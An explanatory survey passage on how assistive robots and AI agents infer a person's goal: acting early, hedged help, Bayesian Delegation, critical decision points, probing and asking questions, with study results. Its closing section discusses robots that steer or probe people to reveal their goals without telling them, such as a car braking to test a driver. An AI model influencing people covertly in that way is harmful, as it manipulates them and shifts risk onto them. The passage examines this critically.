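The robot was 2.5 seconds faster when it anticipated the request than when it waited. Even when it guessed wrong, it was 1.4 seconds faster on average, partly because about half of the wrong guesses were for a fruit next to the right one, so the arm was already close. If a wrong guess does no harm, the break-even belief is zero, so a threshold of 0.43 is not reckless.

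The robot guessed less accurately than earlier results had suggested, so it mattered a great deal that its mistakes caused little delay. On earlier recordings of people ordering sandwiches, the classifier had predicted the request correctly 76% of the time, about 1.8 seconds in advance. With the smoothies, it was right 56% of the time. In 8 of the 53 errors, the person hadn't looked at any fruit before asking, and in another 18 they had looked only at fruits they didn't ask for. When people looked at the fruit they wanted, the robot was right 77.5% of the time. At the coffee counter, where a wrong lid adds 10 seconds, acting early would save 2.2 seconds per customer at 76% accuracy but add 1.1 seconds at 56%.

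Eight people said they preferred the anticipating robot. Of the two who preferred the other robot, one said being read felt "freaky" and one said the arm had set off in the wrong direction.

Both experiments compared a robot that starts early with one that waits for the part or the request. They are good evidence that acting before being certain can be better than waiting, at least when mistakes do little harm. Neither experiment tested several thresholds, so they can't confirm which one is best.

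Early help also has to be fast enough to be useful. In *Initiative in Robot Assistance during Collaborative Task Execution*, Baraglia, Cakmak and colleagues had 18 people arrange objects on a tray with a robot that either helped whenever it could, waited until they seemed stuck, or waited until they asked. The robot knew the final arrangement, so it could not help with the wrong goal. Thirteen people liked it best when it helped whenever it could, and 14 liked it least when it waited until they seemed stuck. The robot did about half the work when it helped whenever it could, but the task took about as long as when it waited until people seemed stuck, probably because it moved much more slowly than they did. The task took longest when people had to ask for help.

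### The same AI at two speeds

Software can have the opposite problem and act much faster than its partner. Roessling, McDonald and Gonzalez, in *Temporal Alignment Impacts Human–AI Collaboration in a Cooperative Task*, tested this with a version of Overcooked, a cooking game in which two players put onions in a pot, plate the soup and deliver it. Their AI had learned by playing with copies of itself. In the first study, it acted once per frame. *CoGrid & the Multi-User Gymnasium* (McDonald and Gonzalez, 2026), which describes the experiment's software, gives 30 to 60 frames per second as typical for real-time tasks. No person can make decisions that fast. In the second study, the same AI paused between actions for intervals taken from recordings of human players.

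After exclusions, 91 people played with the fast AI and 85 with the slowed one, for 20 rounds each. Roessling and colleagues compared these mixed teams with 62 pairs of people and with pairs of AIs.

| Measure | Fast AI | Slowed AI |
|---|---|---|
| Mixed team's deliveries divided by those of the best unmixed team | 0.13 | 0.75 |
| Balance of work within mixed teams (higher is more even) | 1.27 | 1.39 |

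Mixed teams delivered fewer soups than pairs of people or pairs of AIs at both speeds. With the slowed AI, the differences were much smaller but still statistically significant (p = 0.04 and 0.03, respectively).

The rise from 0.13 to 0.75 probably makes the improvement look larger than it was. In the first study, the best unmixed team was a pair of fast AIs. Slowing the AI removed the AI pair's advantage over pairs of people, so the second ratio compares mixed teams with a weaker unmixed team. Roessling and colleagues do not directly compare how many soups the mixed teams delivered at the two speeds.

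The change in how people and the AI shared the work is better evidence, because it doesn't depend on the other teams. With the fast AI, people did more than their partner at every stage, from onions to delivery. With the slowed AI, the partners specialized. The AI contributed more to placing onions than to the other jobs, and people concentrated on plating and, to a lesser extent, delivery. They also split the work more evenly, and the difference between the two studies was fairly large (0.73 standard deviations).

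The AI could act on every frame, yet it did less than its human partner. Roessling and colleagues point out that it had trained only with partners as fast as itself, so it had never encountered one who stood still for many frames. The slower pace may have helped people follow what the AI was doing, or it may have returned the AI to conditions in which its training worked. To find out which, the researchers suggest training an AI with partners who act at many different speeds.

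## Can an assistant help before it knows the goal?

While the customer is still reaching for the cups, the helper can walk to a spot between the two drawers. This saves part of the trip whichever lid is needed. The thresholds in the previous section don't account for this option.

Designers often build assistants that work out the person's goal before helping. In *Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization for Teleoperation and Teaming*, Javdani, Admoni and colleagues (2017) call this predict-then-act and argue that the help often comes too late. Their main evidence is a feeding task in which people used a joystick to move a robot arm until its fork was directly above one of three bites of food. The joystick controlled only two of the arm's six kinds of movement at a time, so people pressed a button to switch between three modes. A predict-then-act assistant helped only 31% of the time and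 took 29.4 seconds on average to become confident enough to start. With the method Javdani and colleagues proposed instead, people finished the whole movement in 18.5 seconds on average.

The hardest part of the task also came first. People had to turn the fork to point downwards, which took several mode switches, before they steered it towards a bite. This turn was the same for every bite, so the assistant couldn't use it to infer which one the person wanted. By the time the assistant could infer the bite, only the easy part was left. One participant complained that "most of the hard work was done by me".

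The 31% figure depends partly on this assistant's measure of confidence, which was the distance from the fork to the nearest bite. A better predictor might have let it start helping sooner, but no predictor could have inferred the goal from the joystick while the person was only turning the fork.

### Choosing the best action on average

Javdani and colleagues treat the goal as a hidden fact and choose the action that is best on average over all the goals the person might have:

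$$a^* = \arg\max_a \sum_g p(g)\,Q_g(a)$$

In this formula for hedged help, p(g) is the assistant's belief in goal g, and Q_g(a) is the earlier measure Q, applied to the assistant's action a if g is the true goal.

Suppose a robot can go forward, turn left or turn right, and the person's goal is on the left or on the right. Going forward is worth 3 under either goal. Turning left is worth 5 if the goal is on the left and −5 if it is on the right. If the robot assigns probability p to the left goal, turning left is worth 5p − 5(1 − p) = 10p − 5 on average, which exceeds 3 only when p is above 0.8. By symmetry, turning right is best when p is below 0.2, and going forward is best in between. The table uses the beliefs from the coffee example to compare hedged help with a predict-then-act robot that waits for a belief of 0.8.

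| Belief in left goal | Value of going forward | Value of turning left | Hedged help | Predict-then-act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 3 | 0 | Forward | Wait |
| 0.70 | 3 | 2 | Forward | Wait |
| 0.845 | 3 | 3.45 | Left | Left |
| 0.927 | 3 | 4.27 | Left | Left |

The two robots differ only at the lower beliefs, where the first makes progress and the second does nothing. Lowering the threshold to 0.6 would get the second robot moving sooner, but at a belief of 0.70 it would turn left, which is worth 2 on average, while going forward is worth 3.

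The same choice can be described in terms of regret, which is how much worse an action turns out than the best action for the person's true goal. Going forward always has a regret of 2, because turning the correct way would have been worth 5. Turning left has a regret of 0 or 10. The robot goes forward until the chance of a regret of 10 from turning left is below 20%.

An assistant can hedge only if some action suits several goals. If a robot's hand is midway between two objects and the robot considers both equally likely to be the goal, it has no useful move, because moving towards one object takes the hand away from the other. Many tasks do have shared steps, such as mixing batter that could be used for pancakes or muffins. The robot that Ghose and colleagues built prefers such steps, although it also chooses actions for the information they might reveal.

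### Why hedged help never looks for information

The formula is a shortcut. In the full problem, a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), an action's value also depends on what the assistant will learn and how it will use that knowledge at every later step. Solving the POMDP exactly is generally impractical for an arm that moves continuously.

Javdani and colleagues instead use an approximation called hindsight optimization, or QMDP. It assumes that the assistant will learn the true goal immediately after its next action. If V_g is the value of carrying on as well as possible when the goal is known to be g, the value of being uncertain becomes

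$$V(p) = \sum_g p(g)\,V_g$$

The designer can then work out the best behaviour for each goal separately and average the results. In the joystick experiments, this was fast enough for the robot to choose a new movement 50 times a second.

An assistant that expects to learn the goal in a moment, whatever it does, has no reason to spend time finding out sooner. It would never ask "left or right?", even if it could.

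The same optimism can also make an assistant wait too long. In the lid example from the previous section, the helper's best choice was to fetch the large lid once two steps in a row had leaned left. At that point, a helper using the hindsight approximation would value waiting at 4 seconds instead of 2.11, because it would expect to know the right lid by the next step. It would keep waiting until four steps in a row had leaned left.

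Javdani and colleagues think the approximation suits shared control because the person keeps steering, so the robot gets information without any effort. To seek information, the robot would have to move the arm to where the person's next input would differ most between goals, which might go against the person's wishes. A wrong arm movement is also usually easy to correct, unlike a trip to the wrong drawer.

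Lazarski and Fisac identify tasks in which the assumption is exactly right. A person who expects the robot to interpret their action must have a different best action for each goal, and choosing it must leave the team no worse off. In their block task, someone who wants the second shape can place the next block at the side or on top. Placing it on top makes the robot more likely to respond correctly, so a person who thinks about this will place it there. A side block can then only mean the first shape, and a robot that reasons this way knows the goal after one move.

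If a robot interprets the blocks literally and starts out more than two-thirds confident that the person wants the second shape, no move by a person who wants the first will correct the robot. Under the cleverer interpretation, however, someone who wants the second shape and places a side block without thinking about the robot would make it certain of the wrong goal.

### Three experiments on hedged help

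Javdani, Srinivasa and Bagnell (2015), in *Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization*, introduced the method, and the longer 2017 paper reports three experiments with it.

In the first study, 10 people with experience in robotics used joysticks to make a robot grasp a canteen, a block and a cup. They were faster and used the joysticks less with hedged help than with predict-then-act, but they felt less in control. They tended to prefer predict-then-act, with an average rating of 2.9 on a scale from 1 (strongly prefer predict-then-act) to 7 (strongly prefer hedged help). The preference was not statistically significant with so few people. One participant found the hedging robot faster after some practice but added, "I still don't like feeling it has a mind of its own". Some people learned to let the robot do most of the work and only nudged it towards the right object, while others kept pushing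 against it.

The feeding experiment recruited 23 people and analysed data from 22. Each person tried hedged help, predict-then-act, control without help, and a fully automatic robot that chose the bite itself. With hedged help, people succeeded more often, finished faster, switched modes less and moved the joystick less than with predict-then-act, although the difference in success was only just significant (p = 0.0498). Eight people never switched modes with hedged help. Predict-then-act was not significantly better than no help on success, time or mode switches.

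This time, people ranked hedged help above predict-then-act. They did not rank it significantly above controlling the arm themselves, even though it was much faster. The fully autonomous robot was faster still, but some people disliked it because it ignored which bite they wanted. With hedged help, if the camera had located a bite slightly wrongly, the robot kept pulling the fork back to the wrong spot while the person tried to correct it, and people could not easily work around this.

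In both tasks, the robot and the person moved the same arm, but in the third experiment they had separate jobs. The person tied ribbons around four boxes while the robot stamped them, and the two could not easily work on the same box at once. The hedging robot moved towards boxes that the person was unlikely to choose and kept adjusting. The predict-then-act robot waited until it was 50% sure of the person's box, picked a different one and stopped watching. A third robot stamped the boxes in a random order fixed in advance. The researchers recruited 28 people and analysed the times for 26.

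| Measure | Fixed order | Predict-then-act | Hedged help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average time until both had finished | 58.6 s | 60.6 s | 65.9 s |
| Average time the robot took | 46.4 s | 56.7 s | 64.6 s |
| Sessions with a collision | 12 of 26 | 8 of 26 | 0 of 26 |

Hedged help was slowest because the robot moved more slowly while constantly replanning, and it usually finished after the person. People stood idle for an average of 0.46 seconds with the hedging robot and 1.62 seconds with the fixed order, a significant difference. Hedged help did not significantly reduce idling compared with predict-then-act.

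The lack of collisions is impressive, but hedging may not be the cause. The predict-then-act robot ignored the person once it had chosen a box, and a version that kept watching might also have avoided collisions. People's ratings depended on whether they had experienced a collision, and the method made no further difference.

Together, these experiments make a good case for hedging when early steps are tedious and the same for every goal. They give much less reason to expect hedging to save time when the person and the robot have separate jobs.

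### When waiting costs little

Even an assistant that can't hedge may lose little by not knowing the goal. Aronson and Admoni (2022), in *Gaze Complements Control Input for Goal Prediction During Assisted Teleoperation*, give the example of someone steering a robot towards one of two targets. At first, the robot can only make progress towards either target by going right, so the person's input doesn't reveal the goal, but the robot can help without knowing it. Later, the robot must go up or down depending on the target, so it needs to know the goal, and the person reveals it by steering up or down.

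Aronson and Admoni turn this into a bound on the average regret of hedged help:

$$\mathbb{E}[R] \le \frac{R_{\max}}{1 + \dfrac{\exp(R_{\min})}{|A|-1}}$$

R_min is the regret of the second-best action, R_max is the regret of the worst, and |A| is the number of available actions. The proof assumes two possible goals, a finite set of actions, and a person who follows noisy rationality with β = 1. The bound applies once R_min is large enough for the robot to copy the best action whenever it sees the person take it. It shrinks towards zero as R_min grows, provided R_max grows less than exponentially.

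Suppose there are five actions, all the wrong ones are equally bad, and the robot starts with an even belief.

| Regret of a wrong action | Chance that the person does not take the best action | Upper limit on average regret |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 0.60 |
| 2 | 35% | 0.70 |
| 5 | 2.6% | 0.13 |
| 10 | 0.02% | 0.002 |

As mistakes become more serious, the limit first rises a little and then falls almost to nothing, because the model relies on the strong assumption that people hardly ever make serious mistakes. If people slipped 5% of the time regardless of the stakes, the limit would keep growing with regret, reaching 0.25 at a regret of 5 and 0.50 at a regret of 10.

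The argument also depends on the robot being able to help by doing the same thing as the person. The helper at the counter has a different job from the customer. At the start of the reach, the customer's best movement may be straight ahead for both cups, while the drawers are in different directions. The customer can then move perfectly and still give the helper no information when it would be most useful.

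Aronson and Admoni show that the bound can also fail when the person and the robot control the same arm. Suppose the best path to a target is diagonal, but the joystick can only move the arm sideways or up and down. The person sensibly goes right first, whichever target they want. The robot could move diagonally if it knew the goal, but it can't tell from the joystick input whether to go up or down. The person is using the controls as well as they can, so the mistake comes from the controls themselves. Aronson and Admoni therefore also tried predicting the goal from eye gaze, which helped when the prediction came early enough.

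The feeding task used the same kind of joystick. Hedging worked well there because the robot could turn the fork while the person was still switching modes, and that movement did not depend on which bite the person wanted.

### Working out who is doing what

In many collaborations, the partners know their shared goal but are unsure who is doing which part. In *Too many cooks*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2020) developed a method for this problem, Bayesian Delegation, and tested it in a simplified version of Overcooked. The agents knew the recipe but could not communicate.

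Each agent keeps a belief about every way of dividing the current sub-tasks among the team. With two agents and two sub-tasks, such as chopping a tomato and chopping a lettuce, there are four possibilities, because both agents might work on the same one. The prior rules out sub-tasks that can't start yet and favours those the team can finish quickly. Each agent then updates its beliefs by Bayes' rule, using noisy rationality for the likelihoods.

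Suppose agents A and B each intend to chop either the lettuce or the tomato, and the four possible combinations start with a probability of 0.25 each. An agent heads towards an ingredient with probability 0.7 if it intends to chop it and 0.3 if it doesn't. A steps towards the lettuce and B towards the tomato. The probability that A is working on the lettuce and B on the tomato rises to 0.49. The probabilities that both are working on the lettuce and that both are working on the tomato each fall to 0.21, and the probability of the reverse division falls to 0.09. Each agent includes its own movements in this calculation as an outside observer would, ignoring what it intended. This helps the agents arrive at similar beliefs without talking.

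Bayesian Delegation then plans for the single most likely division of labor, even if its probability is only 0.49, and chooses again at every step. It is a kind of predict-then-act method with no confidence threshold, and it doesn't average over the alternatives. Acting without a threshold is reasonable when an agent can easily turn around after a wrong step.

Wang and colleagues compared teams of identical agents in nine combinations of kitchens and recipes. The table shows the average number of steps to finish, with each run limited to 100.

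| Method | Two agents | Three agents |
|---|---|---|
| Bayesian Delegation | 35.3 | 34.5 |
| Same prior, never updated | 37.6 | 41.3 |
| Even prior, updated | 50.4 | 56.8 |
| Agents never share a sub-task | 71.6 | 67.2 |
| Each agent does what it can finish soonest | 71.1 | 75.9 |

For two agents, the prior mattered much more than watching the partner. An agent that never updated its beliefs was only about two steps slower, while one that updated from an even prior was 15 steps slower. Watching mattered more with three agents, and with a salad that the team could assemble in several orders. Agents that never updated their beliefs sometimes got stuck, each holding an ingredient and neither putting it down for the other. When Wang and colleagues paired different kinds of agents, Bayesian Delegation averaged 48.3 steps, barely better than 48.8 for the method with an even prior.

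Wang and colleagues also asked 45 people to watch pairs of agents and judge what each was doing. Bayesian Delegation matched their judgements better than the other methods did, but none of them played alongside it. *Improving Multi-Agent Cooperation using Theory of Mind* (2020) tested teams that included human players in a similar cooking game. AI partners that inferred intentions were better teammates than those that did not, and they seemed to help more when sub-tasks were far apart and a wasted trip took longer.

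### Shared autonomy in 2025 and 2026

Recent systems use both hedged help and predict-then-act. Genua, Tabasso and colleagues (2026), in *Intent-Informed Model Predictive Control for Shared Autonomy in Remote Manipulation Tasks*, describe a robot arm at Amazon that infers which item an operator wants from joystick movements and gaze. Leaving out rotation and safety limits, the robot chooses positions x that minimize

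$$\hat{H}\,\|x - x_{\text{person}}\|^2 + (1-\hat{H})\sum_g b(g)\,\|x-g\|^2$$

The first term keeps the arm close to where the person is steering it, and the second draws it towards each item in proportion to the belief b(g). Ĥ is the entropy of the belief, scaled to be 1 when all items are equally likely and 0 when one is certain. With two items, the person's command would get all the weight when the belief in one item is 0.50, 88% at 0.70 and 38% at 0.927. Unlike the method of Javdani and colleagues, this one gives no help when all items are equally likely, even if one direction would bring the arm closer to all of them.

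Twenty people used the new system to pick items from a container. They needed at least 61% less time and 60% less input than with two earlier methods, both of which used distance to decide how much to help. The new system also used gaze, so we can't tell how much of these large gains came from averaging over goals.

Other designers have gone back to predict-then-act, partly because newer models can recognize many more goals. *Casper* (Liu, Shah and colleagues, 2025) describes an assistant that uses a vision-language model to guess what someone steering a mobile robot wants to do. It queries the model several times and stays silent until enough answers agree. It then says its guess aloud, and the person accepts or rejects it by pressing a key. In a study with 13 people, Casper raised the task success rate from 76.4%, when people steered the robot unaided, to 88.9%, and cut the average time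 from 256.0 to 218.5 seconds. Two older ways of guessing the target had success rates of 40.3% and 45.0%, so bad predictions were worse than no help. Casper loses less by waiting than the feeding robot did, because once it is confident it can take over a whole step, such as pouring pasta into a pot.

*I See What You Want* (2026) describes a system that watches part of a remotely controlled task, infers the operator's overall mission, and passes it as an instruction to a vision-language-action model, which turns images and words into robot movements. The instruction names only the predicted mission. If the system rated two missions almost equally likely, the instruction would omit that uncertainty, and the robot model would have no basis for choosing a movement that suited both.

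The simplest way to avoid guessing is to let people say what they want. Javdani and colleagues doubted that this would work well, because some goals, such as exactly where to place an object, are hard to put into words. *Assistron* (Song, Fu and colleagues, 2026) tested a compromise with 17 novices who rearranged objects on a table. They gave spoken instructions and used a joystick to help with grasping and releasing, while the robot made the large movements. They had to give input for only 56.5% of the time and reported less mental and physical effort than with the joystick alone. But they took slightly longer (324.5 seconds against 305.9), completed a little less of the task (91.3% against 96.3%) and trusted the system less. With spoken instructions alone, the robot completed only 13.7% of the task, so knowing the goal was not enough. *SAPS* (2026) also combines a person's steering with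 a pretrained robot model, and reports that this can save time and effort on tasks that need precise movements.

Researchers are also relaxing the original hedging method's assumption that the person has one fixed goal from a known list. *I've Changed My Mind* (2025) presents a method for people who switch goals partway through, though it still needs a list of possible goals. *GUIDER* (2026) instead assigns probabilities to the grasps that are possible in the scene, and other software determines how to help.

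Many of these studies tested people without disabilities, although disabled people are among those most likely to rely on such robots. In *Evaluation of a Vision-Guided Shared-Control Robotic Arm System with Power Wheelchair Users* (Styler, Deng and colleagues, 2025), 12 wheelchair users used a robotic arm to get a drink and make popcorn. Shared control was faster, took less effort and succeeded more often than a joystick, but some participants still did not prefer it. In *Levels of shared autonomy in brain-robot interfaces*, 15 pairs of people controlled robots through brain signals. They succeeded in 12 of 15 trials with shared autonomy, 10 with full automation and only 2 when they did most of the steering. The difference between 12 and 10 could easily be due to chance, and full automation took 151 seconds on average, while shared autonomy took 425.

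## Can an assistant act so that the person's goal shows sooner?

An assistant that uses the hindsight approximation can choose actions that suit several goals, but it never chooses an action to learn which goal the person has. Ghose and colleagues designed a robot that helps a person cook and also tries to create situations in which the person's next step will show which meal they want.

In an example from Ghose and colleagues, a person's steps so far fit either oatmeal or a parfait. Both dishes need oats and a spoon, but oatmeal also needs salt and a parfait needs sugar. Fetching the sugar would waste the robot's turn if the person wanted oatmeal, so the robot fetches the spoon instead. The person then gets the sugar, and the robot, now confident that the meal is a parfait, brings a glass. Getting the sugar is a distinguishing action, one that the person would take under one goal but probably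 not under the other. The robot left that step to the person, who knew which ingredient was right.

### Critical decision points

Ghose and colleagues call a situation a critical decision point if the person's possible goals call for different next actions. To find these points, the robot needs to know how probable each action would be under each goal. It works this out from a "policy bank", a collection of ways to reach every goal, such as the different orders in which someone might add the ingredients. It then compares the goals in pairs and adds up the differences:

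$$M(s,H) = \sum_{i<j} D\big(\bar{\pi}_i(a \mid s,H),\; \bar{\pi}_j(a \mid s,H)\big)$$

Here s is the current situation, H is the history of actions so far, and π̄ᵢ gives the probability of each next action a under goal i, averaged over the policy bank. D can be any symmetric measure of how much two sets of probabilities differ. The situation is a critical decision point if M is above a threshold the designer chooses.

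One option for D is half the sum of the absolute differences between the probabilities, which ranges from 0 to 1. Suppose three items are still missing in the breakfast example (the spoon, the oats, and either the salt or the sugar, depending on the goal) and the person picks one of them at random. The two goals differ only in the third item, so D is 1/3, which is also the chance that the person's next step reveals the goal. If the robot fetches the spoon, D rises to 1/2, and if it also fetches the oats, D rises to 1. By fetching the items that both goals need, the robot makes the person's next step more likely to reveal the goal.

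This measure weights every pair of goals equally. With 30 recipes there are 435 pairs, and a situation could score highly for separating salads from stews even when the robot already knows that the person is making breakfast. Ghose and colleagues see an advantage in ignoring the robot's current belief, because a robot that relies on it may try to distinguish two goals that are both wrong. For cooking, though, they use a version that compares the robot's belief after the actions so far with what it would believe after a possible future.

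### Weighing progress against information

Before each move, the robot builds a tree of possible futures in which it and the person take turns. It considers the five most likely actions at each point and looks four moves ahead, which gives up to 625 futures. Ghose and colleagues write the choice as a cost to minimize. Turned round into a score to maximize, it is

$$\text{score} = \lambda_1 \times \text{generality} + \lambda_2 \times \text{change in belief}$$

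Generality measures how often the same sequence of actions occurs in the policy bank, so steps that many recipes share score highly. The change in belief is larger when a possible future would move the robot's probabilities further from their current values. Ghose and colleagues set λ₁ to 1 and λ₂ to 10 by trial and error. The robot takes the first action on the best path, watches what the person does, and plans again.

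A robot that could solve the full POMDP would not need a separate reward for information, because the solution would already account for how information improves the robot's later help. Here the designer has to choose how much weight to give information.

In the simulation, the person knew which of 30 recipes they were making, but the robot did not. A meal took 18.7 steps on average if neither of them made a mistake. The table shows how many steps each method added.

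| How the robot chose its actions | Average extra steps |
|---|---|
| Critical decision points, using the history | 0.70 |
| Maximizing information gain | 7.02 |
| Critical decision points, ignoring the history | 9.46 |
| Bayesian Delegation | 11.0 |

The best method usually made its first correct guess in the first third of the meal, but it still guessed wrong at times until about halfway through. Even so, it wasted less than one step per meal, presumably because its early actions suited many recipes, so a wrong guess did little damage. So some of the gain probably comes from hedging rather than from learning the goal sooner.

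Hedging alone was not enough, however. When Ghose and colleagues removed the information term, the robot predicted the goal well but kept choosing general actions when the meal needed specific ones, which added steps. When they removed the generality term instead, the robot wasted fewer steps but predicted the goal poorly. The names of the two terms suggest almost the opposite. The results would make sense if people reveal their goal mainly because the robot has already taken the shared steps, which the generality term encourages. The full method did better than either version on every measure.

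The history matters because the same step can mean different things at different times. In a demonstration, the version that did not use the history fetched both a glass and a mixing spoon, although no recipe on the list uses both.

These results come from simulated people who were well suited to the robot. They followed the recipe descriptions that Ghose and colleagues had used to train the robot's goal predictor on 300,000 action sequences. They made no mistakes and kept to one goal from the robot's list. The robot and its simulated partner took strict turns and neither could pass, so the robot had to act even when it had no idea what to do. This probably inflated the number of extra steps taken by methods that commit to a guess, and it means the simulation can't show whether steering is better than waiting. The comparison with Bayesian Delegation is also a little unfair, because that method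 was built for partners who act at the same time, and here it looked only two moves ahead.

Ghose and colleagues also ran all four methods on a real robot arm, with one of the researchers as the partner. Their method took one extra step to make a kale and tomato smoothie, while the others took seven to ten. For a parfait with nuts and chocolate, it took three extra steps, while the others took eight to ten. It lost time on the parfait by fetching strawberries and blueberries, which belong in another parfait on the list. The test shows that the method can run on a robot, but it gives little evidence of how other people would respond, because it covered only two meals and the partner knew the purpose of the experiment.

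### Probing for a reaction

Sadigh, Sastry and colleagues (2016), in *Information Gathering Actions over Human Internal State*, had already built a system that acts in order to learn about a person, in their case a self-driving car that needs to know whether another driver is paying attention. At each step the car earns a reward equal to the drop in the entropy of its belief, plus a reward for driving well:

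$$r = H(b_t) - H(b_{t+1}) + \lambda\, r_{\text{goal}}$$

If the car stays in its lane, attentive and distracted drivers behave much the same, so it learns little about which kind it is facing. Instead, it edges towards the other driver's lane, brakes slightly in front of them, or creeps into a junction, because an attentive driver will react and a distracted one may not. Suppose the car starts with even odds that the driver is attentive, and 90% of attentive drivers slow down when it edges over, compared with 20% of distracted ones. Observing whether the driver slows down then removes an average of 0.40 bits of the initial 1 bit of uncertainty.

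In the user study, eight people drove in a simple simulator with a steering wheel and pedals while either watching the road or playing a game on a phone. The car identified both attentive and distracted drivers more accurately when it probed than when it only observed them. Because it also tried to avoid collisions, it moved back, or braked less, when the driver seemed distracted. Later work has tried to make probing safer and faster. In *Multimodal Belief-Space Covariance Steering with Active Probing and Influence for Interactive Driving* (2026), a merging car tests whether a driver is aggressive, neutral or cooperative while keeping the risk of its manoeuvres below a limit. *Internal State Estimation in Groups via Active Information Gathering* (2025) extends probing to several people at once and seeks a faster method, since the original calculation is slow even for one person.

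Sadigh and colleagues expected the method to work for inferring goals as well as attention. They suggested that a robot arm could deliberately commit to one item to see whether the person objects. In the kitchen, this would mean fetching the sugar to find out whether anyone wants it. The information-gain method that Ghose and colleagues tested was adapted from this approach, and in their demonstration it fetched an onion for the smoothie.

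### Why not just ask?

The robot could also say, "Should the dish be warm or chilled?" In a simulation of the same kitchen, Ghose, Gitelson and colleagues (2025), in *Open-Ended Goal Inference through Actions and Language for Human-Robot Collaboration*, gave a robot the ability to ask questions like this one. The person begins with a vague request, such as "something sweet and healthy", and the robot asks a question when

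$$H(g) > C(t)\,\log n$$

where H(g) is the entropy of its belief, n is the number of plausible goals, and C(t) is the cost of interrupting. The cost is highest just after a question and then falls steadily to a minimum, which discourages the robot from asking several in a row. Dividing both sides by log n gives the same scaled entropy that the Amazon robot arm used. With two goals and C at 0.5, the robot asks at a belief of 0.70 and stays quiet at 0.927. It then picks the question whose answer should reduce the entropy most.

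The table shows the average number of wasted steps in 967 simulated meals, which were 22.7 steps long on average.

| What the robot knew in advance | Without questions | With questions |
|---|---|---|
| No list of goals | 4.90 | 4.10 or 3.12, depending on the language model |
| A list of the 30 recipes | 1.92 | 1.64 |
| The list and many ways to make each recipe | 0.12 | 0 |

An earlier critical-decision-point method, which was given the list but asked no questions, wasted 2.12 steps. Ghose and colleagues later reported 9.46 wasted steps for a version that ignores the history, so results for this family of methods depend a lot on the details.

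Questions were most useful when the robot had the least information. Without a list, it asked 1.94 questions per meal and avoided between 0.8 and 1.8 wasted steps. With the most information, it asked 1.23 questions and avoided 0.12 of a step. If a question and its answer take 5 seconds, asking without a list saves time overall when a wasted step takes longer than about 12 seconds, even with the weaker language model. With the most information, a wasted step would have to take longer than about 50 seconds. In three trials with a real robot, the system needed 12 to 14 seconds just to choose each step, so asking was probably worthwhile there unless the robot already had very good information about the recipes.

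However, the rule measures how unsure the robot is without checking whether the uncertainty matters yet. If the next two steps are the same for every plausible dish, the robot can take them and ask later, or perhaps not at all. *Expected Value of Communication for Planning in Ad Hoc Teamwork* (Macke, Mirsky and Stone, 2021) uses a measure that helps with this, the expected point at which two plans that a teammate might be following will diverge. The robot needs to know whether its own plans diverge before the teammate's do. For example, a hospital robot that fetches medicine for whichever of two patients a physician is about to visit may reach the medicine cabinet while the physician is still in a corridor that leads to both. The robot then has no step left that would serve either patient, and the physician's movements don't yet show which one they will visit, so asking is probably the best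 option.

### What it costs to be asked

The 5-second figure comes from *Exploring the Cost of Interruptions in Human-Robot Teaming* (Mannem, Macke and colleagues, 2023), which turned the hospital example into an experiment. Thirty students walked to one of four stations while trying to remember ten words, and a robot brought the pen they needed there. On the way, the robot asked them where they were going.

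The robot's questions hardly affected the students' memory. Only one of 27 comparisons with the trial without questions was significant, about what chance would produce. But the students rated the robot as less helpful when it asked questions, usually by less than a point on a five-point scale. They found it significantly more distracting when it asked "What station are you going to?" but not when it asked a yes-or-no question. The robot also learned less from yes-or-no questions. With four equally likely stations, asking about one of them yields 0.81 bits on average, while the open question yields the full 2 bits.

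The experiment may overestimate how much people mind a robot's questions. A hidden operator controlled the robot and always had it pick up the right pen, whatever the student answered, so the students never saw a question prevent a mistake. The trial without questions also came first every time.

A robot can make its questions less of a burden by choosing and explaining them well. In a user study in *Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026), a robot learned people's preferences better when it asked about the features it was unsure of. Telling people what each question was about also helped, and doing both helped more.

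Information-gathering actions can annoy people as well. Walker, Weatherwax and colleagues (2020), in *Human Perceptions of a Curious Robot that Performs Off-Task Actions*, showed 264 people videos of a robot that had to check the contents of a box and sometimes looked into another one too. In the last of three experiments, people rated the robot's competence at 4.36 out of 5 when it did only what the user had asked, 3.42 when it made an unexplained detour, and 3.76 when it said that it had thought the extra information would be useful. In another experiment, the rating for a detour also rose a little when the user's next request was for the box that the robot had already checked. The people were only watching, and the robot was exploring boxes, not testing a person, but the results suggest that people are more tolerant of such actions when they can see the point of them. If so, people should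 respond better to an assistant that hands a cook a spoon they were about to need than to either detour.

To compare these options, the table below adds questions and probes to the earlier coffee counter example, in which the helper believes with probability 0.70 that the customer wants the large lid. A clear answer to a question lets the helper fetch the right lid, but asking takes time. The helper could also probe by visibly setting off towards the large lids and turning back if the customer objects. We assume that a helper who turns back can still save 3 of the 6 seconds.

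| What the helper does | Average saving |
|---|---|
| Fetches the large lid | 1.20 s |
| Keeps watching | 1.79 s |
| Asks, and the exchange takes 2 seconds | 4.00 s |
| Asks, and the exchange takes 5 seconds | 1.00 s |
| Probes, and 80% of customers who want the other lid object | 4.32 s |
| Probes, and 20% of them object | 1.98 s |

Asking a quick "Large?" is much better than watching, but a 5-second exchange is worse than guessing. The probe does well because it loses no time when the guess is right, but it relies on customers to speak up when the guess is wrong. If customers tend to keep quiet, it is hardly better than watching. These figures don't include the irritation the helper might cause by asking every customer every morning.

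### Does steering people manipulate them?

A robot that chooses its actions to make someone reveal what they want is influencing them without telling them, and some people will object to this even if it saves time. Ghose and colleagues answer part of the objection by noting that their robot never acts only to infer the goal, since each action should also advance the meal. The cook needed the spoon anyway, and having it on the counter left oatmeal and parfait as easy to make as before. Fetching it changed when the person revealed their choice, but probably not what they chose. If the robot had instead fetched the sugar to see how the person reacted, it would have made one dish slightly easier, and someone with only a weak preference might have chosen that dish.

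This defence doesn't cover the car, because a driver gains nothing when the car in front brakes to test them, yet has to react and bear some of the risk. Sadigh and colleagues acknowledged that they had not tested whether people would accept being probed. They also noted that probing could change the person, for example by making a defensive driver more aggressive. *Human-Aware Agentic Driving* (Feng, 2026) raises a similar problem for cars that talk to their drivers. Such a car helps shape the behaviour it observes, so earlier findings about how to read drivers may no longer apply.

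The defence also depends more on the setting than on the method. Ghose and colleagues also used critical decision points in a game of hide-and-seek, where a robot chased another robot steered by a simulated person. The seeker showed itself so that the hider would flee towards a critical decision point, then moved out of sight to see which way the hider went. It caught the hider sooner than two simpler strategies did in all four simulated environments. The method therefore works on someone who is trying to keep their goal secret. The cook is protected because the robot is meant to help the cook's meal succeed and favours steps that leave the choice open.

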